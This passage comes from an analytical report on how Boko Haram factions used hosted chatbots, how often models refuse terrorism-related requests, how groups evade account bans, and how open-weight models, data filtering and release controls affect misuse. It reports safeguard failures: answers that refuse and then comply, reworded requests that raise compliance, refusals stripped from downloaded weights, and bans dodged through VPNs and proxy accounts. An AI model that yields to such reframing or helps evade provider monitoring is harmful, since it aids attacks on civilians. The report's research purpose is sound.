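| Getting motorcycles across the trenches around military bases | Riders crossed a trench in a later attack | The idea came from a film, and the riders practised many times |
| Sending about 20 fighters on a raid instead of 200 | Better-coordinated attacks with smaller units | The group had just lost 60 of 200 men in one attack |
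| Changing the design of explosives | Larger explosions | Experienced bomb-makers, foreign experts or better materials |
| Identifying and maintaining captured weapons | Fighters could use unfamiliar equipment | Manuals, online videos or fighters with military training |

The trench story is the most widely repeated, usually as an example of how AI gave the group a new ability. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died while practising the jump and eight succeeded. One former commander told Juelich that "trial-and-error can kill you" while AI gives accuracy, but in this case the group still went through a lot of deadly trial and error after asking the chatbot.

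The advice may still have helped. ISWAP was evidently willing to accept heavy losses to get into a fortified base, and a chatbot may have persuaded its commanders that the jump was possible or saved them some failed attempts. Nobody knows how many riders would have died without the advice.

Some of the former members were open to the idea of weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. But the weapons they described were conventional, and neither faction has acquired chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

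### How far to trust the testimony

Juelich's study documents what former members believed AI had done for them. She had no chat logs, seized laptops or company records to check their accounts against, and she acknowledges that she could not independently corroborate several of their claims. She does not claim to have measured how much AI improved the group's abilities, or that it made any attack possible that would not have happened otherwise.

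Memory is one source of error. The interviewees were describing events from a year or more earlier, and software names are easy to get wrong. DeepSeek, for example, had a chatbot before 2025 but became famous only in January of that year, after most of them had apparently left. Some may have used it in 2024, while others may have attached a name they learned later to a tool they had only seen on somebody else's screen.

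The interviewees may also have had reasons to exaggerate. A man who wants to seem important may describe his old unit as more advanced than it was, and one who notices that a foreign researcher is interested in AI may overstate its role. Attributing a bomb to foreigners and AI shifts some of the blame away from the person who built it. Fear of prosecution, however, would give interviewees a reason to leave things out.

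Still, the former members probably did not invent the whole story. Members of two rival factions independently described training, special units and restricted access. Their accounts include embarrassing failures, such as the deaths during motorcycle practice, which someone boasting would probably leave out. The equipment was also ordinary, and anyone who can get a laptop, an internet connection and a subscription into a camp can do what they described.

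Both factions were probably using hosted chatbots in an organised way, for military purposes, by 2024. The effect on the fighting is much less certain, because there is no comparison with the same group without AI. *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025), a report for the research organisation Good Governance Africa, says that ISWAP overran at least 16 military bases in the first half of 2025. ISWAP's greater success came soon after the AI training in 2023 and 2024, but the timing alone does not show that AI contributed to it.

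But other things also changed. *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*, from South Africa's Institute for Security Studies, attributes much of the factions' recent success to spying, since they usually gather information on a target before they attack it. Armed drones also spread during the same years. Both factions adopted AI, so comparing them would not isolate its effect. A better test would compare attacks before and after particular commanders received training, using dates from captured documents, but no such study exists.

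### What incident databases add

An incident database can make testimony look firmer than it is. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write entries from news reports. *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), one of its entries, states that the misuse "directly improved their operational capabilities", which Juelich's interviews cannot establish. Anyone who counted such entries as further evidence would be counting her 27 interviewees again, without the caveats.

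Tech Against Terrorism, a charity that works with the United Nations, keeps another list. Dexter Ingram, a former head of the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, reports in *the handler was the app* that it contains more than 30 public cases worldwide in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence, and that these cases are linked to more than 70 deaths.

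A chatbot can be linked to a death without having caused it. If a fifth of a country's adults use chatbots, about a fifth of its attackers would have used one even if chatbots had no effect on violence. The number of cases will rise as AI spreads and as police learn to look for chat logs. Lists of this kind are also least complete where courts and newspapers publish least. The recent attacks and plots in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) all took place in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. A similar case in rural Niger might never reach a court or be recorded in a database.

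### How often chatbots refuse

AI companies responded to Juelich's study mainly by pointing out its age, telling reporters that their models have become more capable since 2024 but also have stronger safeguards, according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. A Google spokesman also said the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the responses neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse. That is hard to reconcile with former members' claims that chatbots helped them cause larger explosions, unless the useful answers came from other companies' models or the former members gave chatbots too much credit.

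Tech Against Terrorism published a test of newer models in the same month. Its researchers sent more than 2,300 requests, based on real terrorism cases, to 27 models. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and in 32% of responses they gave information that the researchers considered usable. The most common failure was an answer that began with a refusal and then supplied the material.

Models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives, but only about a third of those concerning knives, improvised chemical weapons or how to acquire firearms. Ingram reports that a small change in how a request was presented, with the same technical content, raised the share of compliant answers from 17% to 42%.

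The 57% figure is an average across 27 chatbots that varied in safety. Claude and the open-weight model Falcon3 were the safest, while two Mistral models were among the worst. A group that can choose its chatbot will choose one that is less safe than average.

Suppose a unit puts the same question to six chatbots, each with a 32% chance of giving a usable answer. If the chances were independent, the probability of getting at least one usable answer would be:

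1 − 0.68⁶ ≈ 0.90

If each of six chatbots has an 80% chance of refusing a question about explosives, all six would refuse only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Real chatbots tend to refuse the same blatant requests, so these figures overstate the group's chances of getting an answer. Still, one careful company cannot solve the problem if the group can turn to others. Juelich said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that society is only as strong as the weakest provider.

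The test may understate or overstate the risk. The researchers sent only single requests in English, so they did not measure what a trained person could extract over a long conversation, or in Hausa or Kanuri. They covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse they had identified. But an answer that looks usable to an expert in London may not help a fighter who lacks the materials or cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. There is no matching test from 2024, so the result cannot confirm or refute the companies' claim to have improved. It does show that in mid-2026 the safeguards of many models were still easy to get past.

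### What providers can do about accounts

Besides refusing requests, a company that hosts a model can look for misuse by watching how people use an account over time. It knows the email address or phone number behind the account, how the user pays, roughly where the connection comes from and what the user asks. Fifty questions about rifles, trenches and army patrols from several accounts that share a payment card are much more suspicious than a single question about a captured rifle, which might come from a novelist.

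OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable an account, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic has automated detection and a team that investigates threats. A ban is little more than an annoyance for an ordinary user, but an AI unit in a remote camp would have to get new login details from a contact abroad, who takes some risk each time.

Former Boko Haram members described this as a manageable cost. If a provider blocked an account or it became risky to use, they moved to another one. Several features of their system would have made detection difficult:

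- VPNs hid their location, so a provider may have seen a customer in Europe or the Gulf.
- Contacts outside Nigeria arranged subscriptions, so checks on the person paying would have found somebody else.
- A unit could spread its questions over several companies, each of which saw only a part.
- Many of its questions were the same as those of mechanics, film-makers and students.

Stricter identity checks would help against some of this. If a company required everyone who asked about dangerous subjects to provide an identity document and a matching payment card, the Islamic State contacts would need more false identities. But the same checks would first shut out lawful users in Nigeria who lack a suitable document or a card that works abroad.

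Sharing information between companies looks more promising. Anthropic found the Kenyan propagandist described in the previous section because OpenAI had banned the same person and later passed on a warning. Rebecca Hersman, a US national security expert, has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine what they know. Companies see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies have secret reports, and researchers such as Juelich have interviews, but no organisation has access to all three.

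Such a centre might have used Boko Haram's accounts to gather intelligence, rather than just closing them. A group that depends on hosted chatbots sends its questions about future attacks to a foreign company every day. If the company recognised the account and told the authorities, the authorities could learn what the group was planning, at least until it noticed. Juelich briefed Anthropic and Google before publication, but her study does not report that any company confirmed finding the accounts.

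### Mali and the rest of the Sahel

Evidence from the Sahel is much thinner. The most important group there is JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate that fights mainly in Mali and Burkina Faso. DW reports in one sentence that researchers who study JNIM's drones believe the group has used AI to help modify them. DW does not name the researchers or describe their evidence.

The Timbuktu Institute, a think tank in Senegal, published a study of Mali in September 2026 that found JNIM made limited use of AI, while the Russian side used it professionally. This is consistent with the operation that Anthropic uncovered in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write a radio station's daily scripts. A state-backed propagandist can get more from a language model than a fighter can, because a propagandist's main work is writing.

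People often confuse reports of drone attacks with reports of AI use. In a typical attack, a person flies a commercial drone by remote control and decides when to drop the explosive, and no language model is involved. Islamic State was bombing Iraqi troops with modified drones in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. Some former Boko Haram members said they had asked chatbots how to improve their drones, so the two can overlap. But a rise in drone attacks in Mali is evidence that JNIM has more drones and better pilots, not that it uses AI.

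Another claim is that armed groups in the Sahel use offline tools, including an open-weight model from Mistral. If true, this would matter a great deal, because no provider could monitor the groups' use or ban them. Confirmation would therefore have to come from a captured laptop or a witness. Without either, the claim is a plausible warning but much weaker evidence than Juelich's interviews.

A better-documented case of Islamic State supporters using a downloadable model took place online rather than in the Sahel. GNET describes how people on a pro-Islamic State chat server used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to translate propaganda. OpenAI has published Whisper's weights, and the model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The case shows that some supporters are willing and able to use such tools, though translating a video is very different from planning an attack.

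Juelich thinks Islamic State has probably trained its other affiliates too, because it spreads technical skills across its whole network. Its Sahel branch would be an obvious candidate. JNIM is less likely to get help from Islamic State because it belongs to al-Qaeda, although JAS found instructors without being part of Islamic State. iAfrica notes that there is no comparable evidence for al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, and that it would be premature to assume the same has happened there.

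### Fraud and cybercrime

Criminals have a more obvious use for chatbots than armed groups do, because much online fraud consists of writing convincing messages to strangers. Interpol's 2025 assessment of cyber threats in Africa found that cybercrime made up more than 30% of all reported crime in West and East Africa. Countries reported online scams more often than any other kind of cybercrime. Nine in ten countries said their police or prosecutors needed significant improvement to deal with cybercrime.

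These figures measure cybercrime, and nobody knows how much of it involves AI. A victim who loses money to a fake investment adviser usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages, and a police form may have no field for recording it. Cybercrime was also common in the region long before chatbots, so its present scale is weak evidence of how much AI has added.

AI companies can observe how scammers use their products. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts belonging to scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The networks used ChatGPT for tasks such as translating messages and writing material to attract victims. OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. The company has an interest in a favourable comparison. The ratio also doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevents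 more fraud than it assists, because one successful scammer can reach thousands of people.

The main benefit of AI to a fraudster is probably speed. Suppose someone in Lagos can write to 50 people a day and one in 1,000 sends money, which makes one victim every 20 days. If a chatbot lets the same person write to 500 people a day with the same success rate, that becomes one victim every two days. Better English or French could also raise the success rate, since bad grammar used to be one of the warning signs.

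Refusals are of limited use against this kind of fraud. A polite email asking a company to update a supplier's bank details reads the same whether the new details belong to the supplier or a fraudster. Providers have to look for patterns instead, such as one account posing as twenty different widows seeking companionship. Banks and phone companies may be better placed to stop the crime, because the fraudster still has to receive the money.

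### Faster versions of old methods, or new ones?

Many experts expect AI to make armed groups better at what they already do. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which expects AI's effect to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. Groups often prefer simple methods because these are reliable and because every experiment with a new one risks exposing the group to informers. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by Broekaert and Clarke, criticises the assumption that extremists adopt every new technology quickly and skilfully.

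Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" and thinks it is less likely to lead to new types of attack or new weapons. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, points out that instructions for bombs and 3D-printed guns are already easy to find online. He expects more attacks that involve AI in some way, but doubts that AI will make them more successful.

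Others think chatbots can help in ways that search engines can't. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, says having a coach is very different from finding a bomb-making manual. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can respond to a description of what went wrong. Juelich makes a similar point, and former members told her that bomb-makers kept a laptop beside them and went back to it whenever they got stuck. GNET reported in July 2026 that people who work to prevent extremism fear frontier models are beginning to give those who want to cause mass harm the knowledge to do it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* also raises the possibility that groups could use AI to develop new methods.

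Part of this disagreement is about the word "new". A motorcycle jump was new to ISWAP, though such jumps are familiar from action films. A chatbot trained on human writing can easily pass on a method that is known in one place to people who have never heard of it, and it makes no difference to the soldiers behind the trench that stunt riders had done it before. Juelich's interviews contain several examples of methods that were new to the group, but none of a method that nobody had ever used.

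The experts also disagree about who gains most. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism laws for the British government, expected AI to help lone attackers more than organised groups, and thought the gains might be incremental, according to Computer Weekly. A chatbot is more useful to an attacker who has no experienced colleague to ask, and Boko Haram already had bomb-makers with years of practice. But it also had resources that a lone attacker lacks, including workshops, explosives, people to check the answers and men it was prepared to lose in testing them. In the earlier trial, Kenyan business owners who were already doing well seemed to get more from an AI adviser than those who were struggling, and the same could be true of armed groups.

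Getting the materials may be the hardest part of making a biological or nuclear weapon. Klein notes that a group would still need them, however good a chatbot's advice. It cannot supply a pathogen or enriched uranium, though it might help someone work out how to obtain or make either. Unlike interviews, controlled trials can partly measure how much a chatbot helps.

The models have also improved a great deal since 2024, when Juelich's interviewees were asking them for help. The best chatbots then often made mistakes that an expert would have caught, and could do little without a person to guide each step. Current models work through long technical tasks on their own. Evidence that AI produced only modest gains for Boko Haram in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what the same units could do with the models of late 2026, if the safeguards on those models fail as often.

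## Laboratory measurements of open-weight models: lag, safeguards and uplift

A group like Boko Haram could download a model to avoid having its chatbot accounts closed, and a clinic could download one to keep its patients' records private, but both would usually get a less capable model. The open-weight lag is this disadvantage measured in time, and estimates range from about two to ten months.

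### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest method compares release dates. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, uses it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which covers models released since May 2024. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he takes the day a developer published a model's weights and looks back for a closed model that had already scored at least as well:

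lag = date the weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score

Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag with a fixed version of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, because the firm's better-known index changes its tests from one version to the next. Most of the models he examined were two to six months behind. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag was 95 days for the previous model, Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

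The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, and it grows every day until a better one comes out. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and Fable 5.1's score was 93 days old.

The research group Epoch AI includes this waiting time when it measures the lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it calculated how long it had been since the leading model was no better than the best open-weight model available that day. It compared the models on its own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

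The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. On these scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind. But both scores are estimates with wide margins of error, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up. Under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model's score itself to be higher, the average lag is six months.

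Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared open-weight and closed models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the best closed models manage tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that open-weight models reach that length about four months later. Mozilla calculated that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up within a year. That seems doubtful, because Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has risen slightly from its average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla also advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

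The measured lag depends more on the choice of benchmarks than on any of these details. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a much longer lag on those whose questions are private. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may work harder to raise their scores on public tests. A Kenyan insurer's own paperwork is more like a private benchmark, because no developer has tuned a model to it, so the longer lag probably applies to the insurer's work.

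Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. It did about as well as a Claude model from February 2026 on short tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months, so open-weight models seem to be catching up at hacking.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
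|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, on the day of release | Mostly 2 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, averaged over early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Scores on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Scores on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
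| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Unreleased closed models are mostly missing from these comparisons. Epoch AI gives this as another reason its estimate may be too low.

Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models. Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 highest, followed by models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, the maker of GLM. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. An African ministry that wants the most capable model it can download will therefore usually choose among Chinese ones, although Meta, Google and others publish American alternatives.

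### The wait for a model that fits one GPU

Most people cannot run the best open-weight models on their own hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes even when compressed. Just loading it into GPU memory would take three servers with eight 80 GB GPUs each, and Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 chips for running it. Cassava's site in Cape Town could provide that many, but a district health office could not buy them.

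A clinic, or an armed group with a few laptops, has to wait for a smaller model that is as good as the large ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match a frontier model within a year of that model's release. If a large open-weight model catches up after four months, the smaller one may take up to eight months more.

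The gap at any one time can be large. In September 2026, the best open-weight model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fitted on one GPU scored 23 points below. Even that single GPU may be expensive. Tom's Hardware's example of a model that fits on one chip needs at least 180 GB of memory, more than seven times the capacity of a 24 GB gaming card.

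Developers have made small models easier to use, however. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the Qwen3.5 family came with official instructions and quantised versions for people to run on their own machines. But the wait is probably longer for someone who needs Hausa or Wolof, because small models lose more of their ability than large ones do when they move from English to African languages.

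### Which safeguards survive a download

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove refusals that the developer trained into it. Some models have few refusals to remove. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack a simulated company network.

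Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then used a small AI model to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

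The filtered models knew much less about biological threats but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

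The researchers tested small models and measured the models' knowledge rather than what anyone could do with them. A much larger model might be able to infer some missing facts from related ones. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied by a document or search tool. Filtering therefore hinders someone who doesn't know what to look for more than someone who already has the relevant papers.

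Filtering has been less durable in protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that people could reverse the filtering at relatively low cost. The researchers did not release their models, the withheld data or the fine-tuning code, but the sequences all came from public sources, so others could collect them. Filtering may be less durable in these models because a model that has learned how proteins behave in general needs only a few examples to extend that knowledge to a missing group of proteins.

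### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

Moonshot filtered hacking material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier, and tested a similar version without the filtering for comparison. The test required a model to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

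| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. The new training raised the score by 48 points with filtering and would have raised it by 57 without, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the gain.

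One reason is that Moonshot began removing hacking material late in the model's development. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from a middle stage of training and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Neither account suggests that Moonshot repeated the first and longest stage, as O'Brien and colleagues did, so Kimi K3.1 Pro probably still has whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking during that stage.

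General ability is probably the more important reason. Moonshot kept the training that makes the model a good programmer, and a model that can work out why a program crashes can often work out how to crash it. It can also read unfamiliar code, test an idea and try again after a failure. A developer could remove every text about hacking from the training data and still have a model that is fairly good at it. Filtering should work better where success depends on specific facts that a model cannot deduce, which may be why the results in biology looked stronger.

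Filtering did little visible harm to ordinary coding. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Filtering mainly harms people who need the missing skill for a good purpose. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports Moonshot's view that open-weight models can help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A bank in Accra with an old system would want the version that solved 90.5% of the tasks. Similarly, a model with no knowledge of dangerous viruses would be less useful to a Nigerian laboratory that studies Lassa fever.

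A criminal who wanted a model for hacking could choose DeepSeek's, which scored higher than the filtered Kimi. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Filtering would also have made little difference to much of what Boko Haram's AI units asked about, because vehicle repair, motorcycle jumps and journey planning draw on ordinary knowledge that no developer would remove.

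### What novices gained in the laboratory

Test scores cannot show how much a model helps a person, so researchers have run experiments to measure this effect, known as uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the most realistic one. Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet. The participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks chosen to resemble the work of producing a virus.

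In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. A difference of one person is not meaningful. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 may therefore have helped novices somewhat, but they did not make them competent laboratory workers.

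AI helped much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert results. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

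These results suggest that lack of information was not the main obstacle in the laboratory. A chatbot can explain how to keep cells alive, but the person still has to handle them without contamination and notice when something looks wrong. Similarly, in the Penda trial in Nairobi, AI improved clinicians' written plans without clearly changing what happened to patients.

The laboratory trial is out of date as a guide to frontier models, but it has become more relevant to open-weight ones. In April 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading models when the trial began. So within a year of the trial's start, anyone with enough hardware could download and run a model with at least the same general ability, though its knowledge of biology might still be worse.

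### Why an insurgent group is a different case

Unlike the trial's participants, Boko Haram's bomb-makers were experienced, and they were making bombs rather than trying to produce a virus. People with years of practice already have the manual skill that the participants lacked, so they may find a chatbot's advice easier to use. But they may also already know most of the information it provides. The trial cannot show which effect is larger, because it included no experienced people.

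An organised group can also try again. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 55% chance. The chance of completing the project is:

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

If the group can attempt each step twice, the chance of getting through a step rises to 80%, since 1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80. The chance of completing the project is then:

0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33

More time and a second set of materials would raise the chance of success more than sixfold, even without AI. A group can also give each step to its most skilled member, whereas the trial assessed each novice alone on every task.

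Conventional attacks don't require success at every step of a difficult series either. A group gains something if a chatbot helps it repair one more truck or plan a slightly better route, even if the rest of the advice is useless. A trial that records only whether people complete a whole project would miss these gains.

The comparison group differs too, because Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, while Boko Haram's members could also ask foreign instructors and their own experts.

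It would be unethical to run a trial in which insurgents build weapons, but researchers could ask experienced mechanics to repair an unfamiliar engine with or without a downloaded model on a laptop. That would at least measure how much a small model helps skilled people with practical work, which would also be useful to know for African workshops.

### Tasks that a model can do itself

A person's skill matters less in hacking, because a model can carry out much of the work. CAISI reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same early tests.

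A model well behind the frontier can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them as updates, so even a bank that installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a time. The $1,000 covers only the model's work. An attacker would still have to choose a victim, get that person to open a harmful page and profit from the result, and the experiment did not measure how hard those steps are.

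## What controls on open-weight release could and could not achieve

Results such as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox have led some people to call for limits on the weights that developers may publish. Whether a limit is worth having depends on the marginal risk of a release:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

An attacker who cannot get a new model's weights can still use search engines, hosted chatbots and every model already online, so some harm would usually occur without the release. Suppose criminals would steal $10 million a year from a country's banks with existing tools, and $11 million if they also had the new model. The marginal risk, meaning the harm the release adds, is $1 million a year. The police might find traces of the model in thefts worth $5 million, because criminals would also use it for thefts they would have committed anyway. In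 2024, Kapoor and colleagues argued for comparing harm with and without a release, but found too little research to do this for most kinds of misuse.

Judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of models already available, can be misleading when several developers release similar models. On Moonshot's hacking test, for example, the unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro beat DeepSeek's model by only about five points, so publishing it would have added little risk. The next developer can then justify a release by comparing its model with Kimi. After ten such releases, anyone can download a model that few people would have agreed to publish if they had compared it directly with DeepSeek's.

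### The argument for controls

The argument for restricting a release has five premises:

1. The weights add something dangerous.
2. The people who would misuse the weights can obtain and run them.
3. The rule binds every developer able to release such a model.
4. Defenders can use the time it gains.
5. Lawful users lose less than the harm avoided.

How much danger downloadable weights add depends on the kind of attack. The evidence of added danger is strongest for hacking, where the model carries out much of the attack. In biology, AI helped novices a lot with computer-based tasks but made no significant difference in the laboratory. For attacks like Boko Haram's, downloadable weights add little danger as long as hosted chatbots answer the same questions.

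The best argument for controls despite this mixed evidence is that better evidence may come too late. A laboratory trial takes months to run and report, and nobody can recall weights published in the meantime. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in the company's statement of July 2026. He is concerned about the dangerous ones, because it is difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Anthropic publishes no weights and competes with companies that do, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the point about irreversibility is sound. A developer can correct a mistake with a hosted model more easily than one with published weights, so a government can reasonably demand more evidence of safety before a company publishes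 weights.

People who want to misuse published weights can generally obtain them, but running them is harder. A criminal gang can rent the GPUs for a large model, while an insurgent group with a few laptops has to wait for a model small enough to run on them. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) disputes that weights would stay easy to obtain under a ban. MacCarthy argues that a US ban could reach download sites such as Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, making the models about as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards. He compares such a ban to gun control, which governments enforce even though some criminals keep their guns.

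The argument is weaker for model files than for guns, because a single surviving copy of a model can supply everyone, while a hidden gun arms only one person. MacCarthy is more persuasive about cloud computing, because a gang that hides a file on a disk still needs somewhere to run it, and the largest models need several servers.

The premise that controls would bind every developer is the weakest at present. Chinese labs provide nearly all up-to-date open models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. Lawfare recounts that in June 2026, the day after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and promoted it as free of borders. Z.ai must have prepared the model long before, so the order did not cause the release, but customers who lost access had an alternative within a day.

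MacCarthy proposes making safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States. That requirement could influence Chinese companies that earn money there, such as Z.ai, which sells through Amazon's cloud. It would influence a developer less if it publishes weights for prestige or because its government wants it to.

### How much time a rule could gain

The effect of a rule delaying open-weight release depends heavily on which developers must obey it. Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability in month 0, and the rule forbids the developers it binds from publishing weights with this ability before month 10. A large open-weight model matches the closed model in month 4, in line with Epoch AI's average lag, and a model that fits on one consumer GPU matches it in month 12. Suppose also that a Chinese developer is the first to publish and needs no American weights to build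 its model.

| Who must obey the rule | Large open-weight model | Model for one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 4 | Month 12 |
| American developers | Month 4 | Month 12 |
| American and Chinese developers | Month 10 | Month 12 to 18 |
| American and Chinese developers, with a third country's developer ready in month 7 | Month 7 | Month 12 to 15 |

On these assumptions, a rule for American developers alone would gain no time unless an American company had been about to publish in month 3, in which case it would gain a month. It would also lead users who want the newest open model to choose a Chinese one.

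The range for the small model depends on how developers make it. If they train it independently, it is ready in month 12, after the ban has ended, so the rule does not delay it. If they train it on answers from the large open-weight model, they cannot start until that model comes out, and the small one arrives eight months later. A temporary rule is therefore least certain to delay people who have only a laptop.

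The gain also shrinks if the lag is longer than four months, and on private benchmarks it is eight to ten months. If the large model would arrive in month 9 anyway, even a rule that bound everyone would delay it by only a month.

Six extra months are most useful against hacking, because software companies can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same ability. But someone has to examine the software that African banks and hospitals use, and Anthropic's programme for early defenders had no African member in June 2026. There is no equivalent of a software update to protect people against advice on explosives. Better defences against a biological attack, such as vaccines and laboratories that can detect an outbreak, usually take years.

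### What lawful users would lose

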